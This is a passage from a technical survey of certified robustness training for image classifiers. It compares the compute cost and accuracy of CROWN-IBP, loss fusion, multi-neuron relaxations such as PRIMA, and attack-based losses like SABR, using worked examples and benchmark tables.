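| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutions, 8–16 filters | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutions, 32–64 filters | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest model of Gowal and colleagues | 40,496 | 91,288 | not reported |

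Training the third MNIST network took almost 45 hours with random projections and 17 minutes with intervals, a factor of 156. Random projections would be around 300 times slower than ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' remark that training becomes hundreds of times slower therefore fits the larger networks, but for the smallest CIFAR-10 network, random projections took only about three times as long as intervals.

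Training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training with interval bounds, much less than the operation count suggests. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. The backward pass uses the GPU more fully because it applies the same operation to many rows at once. They also usually ran it only during ramp-up, while ε was growing, and gradually shifted the loss to pure interval bounds. Their CIFAR-10 schedule for the smaller networks had 10 ordinary epochs, 120 epochs of ramp-up and 70 epochs with intervals alone. If the ramp-up accounted for all the extra time for the network with four convolutions, an epoch with the backward pass took about 4.2 times as long as an interval epoch.

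At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept the backward pass until the end of training. The extra computation lowered the best certified error of their largest network from 55.2% with intervals to 46.0%. At ε = 8/255 they returned to intervals after ramp-up, and the improvement was smaller, from 70.8% to 66.9%. They suspect that training on linear bounds alone restricts a network too much at large ε, because the weights stayed small or shrank as ε grew.

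Xu and colleagues timed single epochs, so their figures include the backward pass but no savings from the schedule. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of CNN7 took 56.05 seconds, 4.71 times as long as ordinary training and 2.5 times as long as interval training. An epoch of ResNeXt took 132.70 seconds, 8.98 times as long as ordinary training. Both ratios to ordinary training are below the predicted factor of 11. CNN7 may gain more from the larger number of rows because ordinary training, with only 64 images on each of the four GPUs, leaves more of each GPU idle.

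*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) places linear relaxations among the earlier approaches to certified training, but CROWN-IBP remains competitive when well tuned. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP networks had some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At ε = 2/255, methods that combine intervals with attacks did better. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues bounded each margin separately because this generally gave better networks than loss fusion, which bounds the scalar loss directly.

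The separate-margin version is practical with ten classes. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues could not time it because it ran out of GPU memory. At 201T per step, an epoch of CNN7 would take more than three hours instead of about a minute.

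## How loss fusion removes the dependence on the number of classes

CROWN-IBP sends K − 1 rows back through the network, one for each margin, and puts the resulting bounds into the loss formula. But training only requires the loss, which is a single number. In loss fusion, Xu and colleagues treat the loss itself as the network's output and bound it directly, so the backward pass carries one row regardless of the number of classes. This made linear bounds feasible on datasets with hundreds of classes, but in practice the single row can give a looser bound than separate rows would.

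### From K − 1 rows to one

The cross-entropy formula is the logarithm of a sum, here called S:

$$L = \log S, \qquad S = 1 + \sum_{i\neq y} e^{-z_i}$$

The logarithm increases with S, so an upper bound on S over the box gives an upper bound on the robust loss. To get one, the program replaces each exponential with a straight line, much as it does with a ReLU. Suppose it knows that the margin $z_i$ lies between $\underline{z}_i$ and $\overline{z}_i$. The exponential curve bends upward, so the line that joins its two end points lies above it:

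$$e^{-z_i} \;\le\; e^{-\underline{z}_i} - s_i\,(z_i - \underline{z}_i), \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{-\underline{z}_i} - e^{-\overline{z}_i}}{\overline{z}_i - \underline{z}_i}$$

The program needs no lower line, because every exponential enters S with a positive sign. Adding up the upper lines gives

$$S \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{i\neq y}\big(e^{-\underline{z}_i} + s_i\,\underline{z}_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{i\neq y} s_i z_i$$

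Only the last sum depends on the input. It is a weighted sum of margins, and each margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the sum has a single row of coefficients. The program propagates this row back to the input as it would for one margin and obtains a lower bound B on the sum. Substituting B gives an upper bound $\overline{S}$, and $\log \overline{S}$ is the fused loss.

This sum is more useful than a plain sum of the margins because the weights $s_i$ are largest for the classes whose margins could fall lowest, and those classes contribute most to the loss.

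Loss fusion reduces the complexity of CROWN-IBP from O(Kr) to O(r), the same as for interval bounds. By the earlier count of matrix products, a training step takes 3T for any K, though Mao and colleagues put it at 4T. Computing the K − 1 lines adds a few operations per class.

### When the fused bound is tighter

Xu and colleagues prove that fusion can also tighten the bound. If both methods use the same ranges for the margins, then

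$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L \;\le\; \log \overline{S} \;\le\; \log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the usual bound, which comes from putting each margin's lower bound into the loss. (The paper's main text calls the middle quantity a lower bound of S, but the inequality requires an upper bound, and the proof uses one.) The usual bound amounts to replacing each exponential with a flat line at its highest value, $e^{-\underline{z}_i}$. The sloping line meets the flat line at one end and is lower everywhere else.

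With three classes again, margins of 2 and 3 on the unaltered image, and lower bounds of 0.5 and −0.2, the usual bound on the loss is 1.04. If both margins depend on one input value t between −1 and 1, with $z_1 = 2 + 1.5t$ and $z_2 = 3 - 3.2t$, the first is lowest at t = −1 and the second at t = 1, so no input produces both minimums. Adding the linear upper bounds on the two exponentials gives S ≤ 1.93 + 0.32t, which is at most 2.25. The fused bound is therefore log 2.25, or 0.81, which in this example is exactly the robust loss.

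### What fusion gives up

The theorem's condition usually doesn't hold in training, as Xu and colleagues note in a remark after the proof. Without fusion, the backward pass produces the lower bounds on the margins. Fusion requires the margins' ranges before that pass starts, so the program computes them with interval bounds. Computing them with linear bounds would require the K − 1 rows that fusion is meant to avoid.

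Suppose the worked network's output is the only margin in a two-class problem. Intervals give the range [−56, 32], and the backward pass with a lower slope of 0 gives a tighter lower bound of −42.

| Method | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 56.0 |
| Fused backward pass | 55.8 |
| Separate backward pass | 42.0 |
| True robust loss | about 33 |

The fused loss falls by only 0.17 when the margin improves from −56 to −42. Its straight line rises from almost zero at a margin of 32 to e⁵⁶ at −56, so at −42 it is still at 84% of its full height, and the logarithm of that ratio is about −0.17. The exponential itself is more than a million times smaller at −42 than at −56.

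With narrower ranges, the line stays closer to the curve, so fusion loosens the bound less. If interval bounds put a single margin in [−1, 1] and the backward pass raises the lower bound to −0.5, the interval loss is 1.31, the fused loss is 1.14 and the separate loss is 0.97. In this case, fusion keeps about half of the backward pass's improvement over the interval loss.

The fused loss also depends on the slope of the ReLU's lower line. With CROWN's usual slopes, the backward pass on the worked network gives −66, below the interval bound. The program then evaluates the exponential's line beyond its end point, and the fused loss rises to 56.1, slightly worse than with intervals alone. A lower slope of 0 prevents this, and Xu and colleagues recommend it as an option for training ReLU networks with fusion.

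Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between interval and CROWN-IBP margin bounds during training. The CROWN-IBP bounds were much tighter when ε began to grow, but the difference shrank to almost zero as the network adapted to interval bounds. Loss fusion therefore probably weakens the bound most near the start of the ε ramp-up, when linear bounds improve most on interval bounds.

The bound can also become looser when training mixes linear and interval bounds, as CROWN-IBP does during ramp-up. A weight β, which usually falls from 1 to 0, sets the share of the linear bound. In the *crown_ibp* module of CTRAIN, the software library that Kaulen and colleagues used, the unfused loss averages the two bounds on each margin. The fused loss averages the two bounds on S and then takes the logarithm, so a large interval bound dominates the average. At β = 0.5, the fused loss is at most log 2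 (about 0.69) below the interval loss, however tight the linear bound is.

### Measured epoch times

Xu and colleagues timed fused training on the same four GPUs and with the same batch sizes as ordinary and interval training. In the table, "separate margins" means CROWN-IBP without fusion.

| Dataset | Network | Separate margins (s per epoch) | Fused (s per epoch) | Fused vs ordinary | Fused vs intervals |
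|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | 56.05 | 33.40 | 2.81× | 1.50× |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | out of memory | 90.79 | 4.11× | 1.67× |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | out of memory | 74.78 | 3.86× | 1.71× |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 132.70 | 55.84 | 3.78× | 1.72× |
| TinyImageNet | CNN7 | out of memory | 163.29 | 2.88× | 1.46× |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | out of memory | 513.96 | 3.80× | 1.61× |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | out of memory | 635.50 | 4.77× | 1.56× |
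| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | out of memory | 337.83 | 3.65× | 1.77× |

Fused training took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 200 barely changed this ratio for CNN7 and slightly lowered it for DenseNet and ResNeXt. The ratio rose noticeably only for WideResNet, which has wider layers on TinyImageNet. An epoch with the fused backward pass took 46% to 77% longer than an epoch of interval training.

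On CIFAR-10, fusion made an epoch 1.7 times as fast for CNN7 and 2.4 times as fast for ResNeXt. Based on the operation count, the speedup should be larger, from 11T to 3T, but a GPU processes nine rows at once more efficiently than a single row.

Separate margins do fit in memory on TinyImageNet if the batch is small enough. Xu and colleagues timed training with the largest batches that fit across four GPUs. Without fusion, CNN7 could take 12 images at a time, and an epoch took 4,344 seconds. With fusion, it could take 600 images, and an epoch took 98 seconds, a speedup of 44 times. ResNeXt sped up 47 times, from 5,581 to 119 seconds. *Examples*, in the documentation for their auto_LiRPA library, gives a rounded figure of about 50 times.

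The unfused CNN7 epoch took 196 times as long as an ordinary epoch, close to the predicted factor of 201. It took 72 minutes, less than the three hours estimated earlier, because ordinary training also speeds up at its largest batch, from 57 to 22 seconds per epoch. Fused training took 3.7 to 9.4 times as long as ordinary training in these measurements.

### Datasets that became trainable

Using loss fusion, Xu and colleagues were the first to train networks with linear bounds on TinyImageNet and on the 64×64 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. By the operation count, bounding each margin separately on ImageNet would take about 1,001T per step. They used four graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total, whereas Zhang and colleagues had run some of their CIFAR-10 experiments on 32 TPU cores (Google's AI processors) with up to 512 GB.

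The gains in accuracy over interval training were modest. On TinyImageNet, certified error fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the network, and the lowest was 84.14%, with WideResNet. On the 1,000-class dataset, a WideResNet reached a certified error of 91.27%. Gowal and colleagues had reported 93.87% with intervals, so the share of images with a proof of robustness rose from about 6% to 9%. But the networks and training schedules differed, so the backward pass may not account for the whole improvement.

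As in the original CROWN-IBP, the extra time applies to only part of the run. On the 1,000-class dataset, training used the ordinary loss for the first 100 epochs, the fused backward pass for the 80-epoch ramp-up, and interval bounds alone for the last 60 epochs.

### Later experience

Mao and colleagues used loss fusion in all their CROWN-IBP experiments because CROWN-IBP without it can't handle datasets with many classes. Total training time was 1.9 to 3.0 times that of interval training. On the same type of GPU, the ratio was 2.3 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 3.0 for TinyImageNet, a small increase given that TinyImageNet has 20 times as many classes.

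The extra time didn't always improve certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training with fused CROWN-IBP took 21,000 seconds and reached 32.59%, while training with intervals took 11,000 seconds and reached 35.28%.

The table compares the certified accuracies of these networks from Mao and colleagues with those of networks from Kaulen and colleagues, who did not use loss fusion on CIFAR-10.

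| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Intervals | 55.99% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Intervals | 35.28% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 32.59% | 34.41% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Intervals | 19.82% | 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 22.14% | 22.20% |

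On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP improved by 3.8 and 1.8 points, while training with intervals, which fusion doesn't affect, hardly changed. On TinyImageNet, where Kaulen and colleagues presumably kept fusion, CROWN-IBP hardly improved. This suggests that bounding the margins separately helped. But Kaulen and colleagues also retuned every other setting, and CROWN-IBP has more settings to tune than interval training does, so fusion may explain only part of the difference.

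The tuning results also suggest that separate margins are more useful at ε = 2/255 than at ε = 8/255. The best networks at 2/255 kept a substantial share of linear bounds until the end of training, so a looser fused bound would affect the whole run, whereas the best final share at 8/255 was close to zero.

### Evaluating without fusion

Fusion is less suitable for evaluating a network, because it doesn't bound each margin separately. A fused bound can still prove robustness if $\overline{S}$ is below 2, since a margin of zero or less would raise S to at least 2. But this test is unnecessarily strict when there are many classes. With 200 classes and every margin equal to 5, the network is clearly right, but the test fails because S is 1 + 199e⁻⁵, or about 2.34.

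Programs therefore return to separate margins to count provably robust images. CTRAIN reports no certified error from a fused training step, and its training module, *CROWN IBP*, keeps an ordinary version of the bounded network alongside the fused one. Mao and colleagues train with fusion but certify the finished networks through their margins, first with intervals, then with CROWN-IBP, and then with a complete verifier.

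The separate rows increase the share of images proved robust at this stage. For the fused CROWN-IBP network at ε = 2/255, intervals proved robustness for 49.92% of the test images, and the backward pass raised this to 54.86%. The extra computation is small compared with training, because the program bounds each of the 10,000 test images once and computes no gradients, whereas a 160-epoch CIFAR-10 training run processes eight million images.

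### How many classes are few enough

With two classes there is only one margin, so fusion saves nothing and can only loosen the bound. With ten classes, an epoch took 1.7 to 2.4 times as long with separate margins as with fusion at a fixed batch size, and up to 3.6 times as long when each method used its largest batch. Kaulen and colleagues accepted this overhead even in a search of 300 training runs. With 200 classes, the overhead is prohibitive on Xu and colleagues' hardware. An 80-epoch ramp-up for CNN7 on TinyImageNet would take about four days with separate margins and a little over two hours with fusion.

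## The cost of multi-neuron relaxations

CROWN and the methods based on it bound each ReLU separately between two lines. Even the best lines leave some looseness, because the neurons of a layer share their inputs and so can't take every combination of values that their separate ranges allow. Multi-neuron relaxations add linear constraints on several neurons at once. Verifiers can prove more networks robust this way, but they typically take ten seconds to eight minutes per image, while an interval training step handles 128 images in a fraction of a second.

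### The limit on bounding neurons separately

The smallest convex region around a single ReLU's curve is a triangle. Its upper side is the upper line of the linear relaxation, and its lower sides are the lines y = 0 and y = z. CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron, but a linear-program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints, can use the whole triangle. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, recounts how Salman and colleagues (2019) solved such programs for every hidden neuron. This took a great deal of computation but did little to close the gap between fast approximate methods and exact verification, a limit researchers call the convex relaxation barrier.

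*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the barrier with two hidden neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the neurons receive s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. The output is ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(t).

Both s and t range over [−2, 2], so their upper lines are s/2 + 1 and t/2 + 1. Substituting these lines gives

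$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; 3 + 1.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 \;\le\; 5$$

The bound reaches 5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where s = 0 and t = 2. At that point ReLU(s) is 0, but its upper line allows 1. The output never exceeds 4. Using the full triangles doesn't help, since the upper lines cause the error.

The separate ranges don't record that |s| + |t| is at most 2, so s and t can't both be far from zero. Because 2·ReLU(s) − s equals |s|, this fact is a linear constraint on the inputs and outputs of the two ReLUs:

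$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - s - t \;\le\; 2$$

Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same inequality with 4 on the right. The joint constraint lowers the bound on the output from 5 to 4, which is exact.

### Building joint constraints

Singh and colleagues call their method k-ReLU, where k is the number of neurons in a group. It works as follows:

1. The program runs DeepPoly, a single-neuron method with the same bounds as CROWN, to find the unstable neurons and their ranges.
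2. It divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
3. For each group, it bounds every sum of the ReLU inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. With two neurons, these are s, −s, t, −t and the four combinations ±s ± t. The bounds enclose the group's possible inputs in a polytope, a region with flat sides.
4. It cuts the polytope wherever an input changes sign. This leaves up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and every ReLU is linear within a piece.
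5. It computes the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The hull has 2k dimensions, because each neuron contributes an input and an output. Its flat sides are the joint constraints.
6. It adds these constraints to a linear program that describes the network, and a solver finds the lowest possible value of each margin.

Computing the convex hull for a group of k neurons takes time exponential in k in the worst case, so Singh and colleagues computed it directly only for groups of two or three. For a group of five, they computed the hulls of its ten subsets of three neurons and used all the resulting constraints.

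*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made the hulls much faster to compute. It adds the output variables one at a time and merges the pieces in pairs as it goes. A group of three neurons has eight pieces and needs seven merges: four in four dimensions, two in five and one in six. Most of the merging therefore happens in fewer dimensions than the final hull has.

PRIMA also approximates each merge. An exact algorithm adds the constraints of one polytope to another individually, and the number of corners can grow quadratically with every addition. PRIMA adds them all at once, so the number grows quadratically only once. The resulting region can be slightly larger than the true hull but never smaller, so the constraints remain valid.

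For a group of four ReLUs, computing the exact hull took several minutes, while PRIMA's approximation took less than 50 milliseconds. For groups of three on a small MNIST network, PRIMA was on average 200 times as fast as the exact method and lost very little precision.

### How the work grows

The table counts the work for a layer with 100 unstable neurons.

| Group size k | Sums to bound per group (3ᵏ − 1) | Patterns per group (2ᵏ) | Hull dimensions (2k) | Disjoint groups | All possible groups |
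|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 33 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 | 25 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 | 20 | 75,287,520 |

With disjoint groups, the work grows linearly with the width of the layer. But each group of three neurons still needs 26 bounds, compared with six for separate ranges. Full CROWN, which is already far too slow for training CNN7, would have to propagate more than four times as many rows backward for these neurons, even before computing any hull or solving any linear program.

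Overlapping groups capture more of the dependencies, but using every possible group is impractical. PRIMA splits a layer into sets of, say, 100 neurons and limits how many neurons two groups may share. If two groups may share only one neuron, each of the 4,950 pairs in a set can appear in at most one group. A group of three contains three pairs, so a set has at most 1,650 such groups. Müller and colleagues found that many small groups worked better than fewer large ones, and they used groups of three (k = 3) in all their experiments.

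Bounding a whole layer jointly would give the tightest constraints a layer-by-layer method can have. But if all 65,536 neurons in CNN7's first convolution were unstable, the number of possible activation patterns would have almost 20,000 digits.

### Measured verification times

Singh et al. and Müller et al. tested the same networks on the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. Each cell below shows the number of images proved robust and the average time per image. The fully connected networks have five or eight hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons.

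| Network | Correct images | DeepPoly | k-ReLU | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) |
| MNIST, 8×100 | 947 | 182 (0.4 s) | 369 (171 s) | 428 (301 s) |
| MNIST, 5×200 | 972 | 292 (0.5 s) | 574 (187 s) | 690 (224 s) |
| MNIST, 8×200 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 736 (40 s) | 775 (11 s) |
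| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 630 | 359 (4 s) | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 245 (91 s) | 249 (64 s) |

The PRIMA times come from different machines, with a GPU for the convolutional and residual networks, so only large differences between the columns mean much. On the fully connected networks, which had ordinary training, joint constraints took roughly 400 to 1,000 times as long as DeepPoly and proved about two to three times as many images robust. Verification of these networks also used an exact solver for some refinement, which accounts for part of both the time and the gain.

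The gains are much smaller on the two networks with certified training, the large MNIST network and the residual one. On the residual network, PRIMA proved only six more images robust than DeepPoly did. Müller and colleagues note that training regularised this network so heavily that even complete verification is practical.

The gain also depends on how much a solver can already prove with separate triangles. Singh and colleagues tested 100 images on another MNIST network, with 3,604 neurons. They proved 20 robust with triangles alone, at 9 seconds per image, and 35 with k-ReLU, which took an average of 477 seconds per image over the whole test.

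Müller and colleagues bounded the steering angle predicted by a driving network with 107,032 neurons. At ε = 1/255, PRIMA took 130 seconds per image, compared with 1.55 seconds for a GPU version of DeepPoly. PRIMA lowered the average worst-case steering error they could guarantee only from 10.35° to 10.17°.

Once PRIMA speeds up the hull computation, the linear-program solver becomes the main bottleneck because it runs on a CPU. An alternative is a dual solver, which gives each constraint a non-negative multiplier and adjusts the multipliers to raise the lower bound. Any such multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Much of its work can also run on a GPU. Müller and colleagues proposed combining PRIMA's constraints with a GPU solver, and the verifier MN-BaB (2022) uses multi-neuron constraints within branch and bound.

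### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Another way to save time is to add joint constraints only where they are likely to help. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, first run DeepPoly and then score each unstable neuron by how much it seems to loosen the output bound. They adapt the score from those that branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose which neuron to split on. Their program picks the two or three highest-scoring neurons from a single layer for joint constraints and bounds each of the others with its own lines.

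For d chosen neurons, the method uses 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them non-zero. That makes 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method tightens each constraint by gradient steps and repeats this for every activation pattern of the chosen neurons. A linear program then uses the constraints to improve the ranges of the other neurons. The number of joint constraints per round does not depend on network size, but each constraint takes longer to compute in a larger network.

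Shmuel and Katz built the method into the verifier Marabou and compared it with DeepPoly and with a version that groups nearly all unstable neurons. They allowed 14,100 seconds per query on machines with two processor cores. The average times cover only the queries that each method solved.

| Method | Solved, of 344 queries | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Joint constraints for a few neurons | 301 | 619 |
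| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

On a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly solved 33 and the version with nearly all neurons solved none. That last version beat the partial method on one of the six networks, solving all 36 queries compared with 29. In each case, Marabou used joint constraints only before its first split and then returned to DeepPoly, because repeating the computation for every subproblem would have taken too long. The networks were small, fully connected MNIST classifiers, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a network like CNN7.

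### What joint constraints can express

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull for all the neurons of a layer together. They prove that even this relaxation gives inexact bounds for some networks, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

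In their example, the first hidden layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the third. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. The relaxation therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0. Bounding several consecutive layers jointly doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network.

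Joint constraints can still do more than separate ones. For any continuous piecewise linear function, Mao and colleagues prove that some ReLU network computes it and has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. Single-neuron relaxations can't achieve this even for the maximum of two inputs. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a network can compute their maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a constraint that links the ReLU's output to x₂ gives the correct value, 1. (k-ReLU would also give 1.5, because it groups only unstable neurons and this network has just one.)

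Building such a network by the method in the general proof requires knowing the exact bounds in advance, because the proof adds layers that clip the output to its exact range. For branch and bound, Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer.

They suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may therefore be more effective, but they leave practical algorithms to future work. They say existing work on certified training focuses on single-neuron relaxations.

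### Why a training step is impractical

The most obvious obstacle is the time per image. PRIMA averaged 13 seconds on the small CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,852 neurons. At that rate, a batch of 128 images would take 28 minutes and an epoch seven and a half days. CNN7 has about fifty times as many neurons. Training could use a simpler version without the exact solver that PRIMA applies to some neurons, but it would have to be thousands of times faster to compete with interval bounds.

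Training also needs the gradient of the bound. When a linear program has a unique solution, its derivative with respect to the constraints can be computed from the solution and the multipliers. But the constraints depend on the network's weights through the convex hull. As the weights change, sides of the hull can appear or disappear, and neurons can enter or leave a group. A program could treat the groups and the hull's structure as fixed during each step, but the gradient would then not account for these changes.

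Multi-neuron relaxations are also hard to run efficiently on GPUs. Interval bounds apply the same matrix products to every image in a batch. With joint constraints, each image has its own unstable neurons and groups, and its hulls have different numbers of sides. The linear programs therefore differ in size and structure, so a GPU can't easily solve a batch of them in parallel. Padding them to a common size would waste time and memory.

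### Whether tighter bounds would train better networks

Even a fast multi-neuron loss might not produce better networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained networks with five increasingly tight relaxations, all of which bound neurons separately, in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for an MNIST network with standard training. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs but keeps linear functions everywhere else. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines as Wong and colleagues. CROWN-IBP here uses the backward pass throughout training, without gradually returning to intervals.

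The table shows certified accuracy in percent, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). "FC" means a fully connected network, and "conv" means a convolutional network.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, FC | MNIST, conv | Fashion, FC | Fashion, conv | SVHN, conv | CIFAR-10, conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
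| Intervals | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

Intervals, the loosest of the five, gave the best result in five of the six columns. Although hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, training with it produced worse networks in every column. The pattern also held with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers.

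Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse than a looser one. They therefore blame the shape of the loss, which makes gradient descent harder in two ways.

Some relaxations make the loss discontinuous. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1 and a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w just below 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. For w just above 0, it uses a line of slope 1, and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient before the jump is zero, so it gives gradient descent no indication of the drop. hBox has similar jumps when a neuron becomes stable, while intervals and DeepZ have none.

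The loss can also be highly sensitive to the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient, each bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the highest possible degree of these polynomials. By their formulas, the degree for the small worked network is 1 with intervals, up to 10 with CROWN-IBP and up to 24 with CROWN or DeepZ. With 100 neurons per layer and the same depth, the degree stays at 1 with intervals, but the limit rises to 20,100 with CROWN-IBP and 60,000 with CROWN or DeepZ. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

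A test with loosened intervals supports the explanation about jumps. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval by a fixed amount and trained an MNIST network to 80.0% certified accuracy. They then used a slightly tighter version that widened the intervals by a varying amount, which introduced jumps. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 81.8%, but with many it fell to 57.0%. A tighter bound can therefore help, as long as it doesn't make the loss too irregular. The researchers also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often worsened another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

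These experiments don't settle the matter for multi-neuron relaxations, which Jovanović and colleagues left out and describe as too computationally demanding. A multi-neuron loss could have similar problems, because PRIMA and k-ReLU start from DeepPoly's bounds, which jump in the same way as CROWN's, and the choice of neuron groups can also change abruptly. The results also concern training on a single relaxation, and Jovanović and colleagues note that mixing CROWN-IBP with intervals often does better than intervals alone.

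### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to them. If u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the changes, the smoothed loss and its gradient are

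$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\theta + \sigma u)\big], \qquad \nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(\theta + \sigma u)\,u\big]$$

Averaging turns a jump in the bound into a slope. In the CROWN example, some of the random changes push w past 0 before w itself reaches it, so the smoothed bound starts to fall earlier and its gradient is no longer zero.

A program can only estimate the average from samples, and each sample requires new bounds for the whole batch. One option is to average ordinary gradients at several randomly changed weights. With ten samples, a CROWN-IBP step on CIFAR-10 would take about 110T instead of 11T. This evens out small irregularities but misses the jumps, because an ordinary gradient doesn't reflect them.

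The formula on the right handles jumps correctly and needs only the values of the loss, so it would work even with a linear-program solver that provides no gradient. But such estimates are very noisy when a network has 17 million weights, so they need many samples. At 13 seconds per image, even ten samples for one batch of 128 images would take more than four and a half hours.

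## The cost of losses that combine interval bounds with attacks

The best certified accuracies of recent years mostly come from losses that combine interval bounds with attacks. Interval bounds overestimate the robust loss and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. The main examples are SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. Each adds attack steps to an interval pass. The number of steps depends on the settings and, for TAPS and STAPS, on the number of classes.

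### What each loss computes in one batch

SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) applies interval bounds to a small part of the box of allowed inputs. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, describe the following steps for each image:

1. A PGD attack searches the whole box for a point with high loss.
2. The program sets a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1. If necessary, it moves the point inward until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original box.
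3. It computes interval bounds for the small box and puts the resulting margins into the loss.

The third step takes as long as ordinary interval training, because the size of a box doesn't affect the number of operations. The best λ was 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255.

MTL-IBP keeps the attack and the bound separate. It computes the loss at an attacked image and the interval loss for the whole box, then takes a weighted average:

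$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

A closely related loss, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses. In most of their experiments, De Palma and colleagues used a single-step attack from a random starting point.

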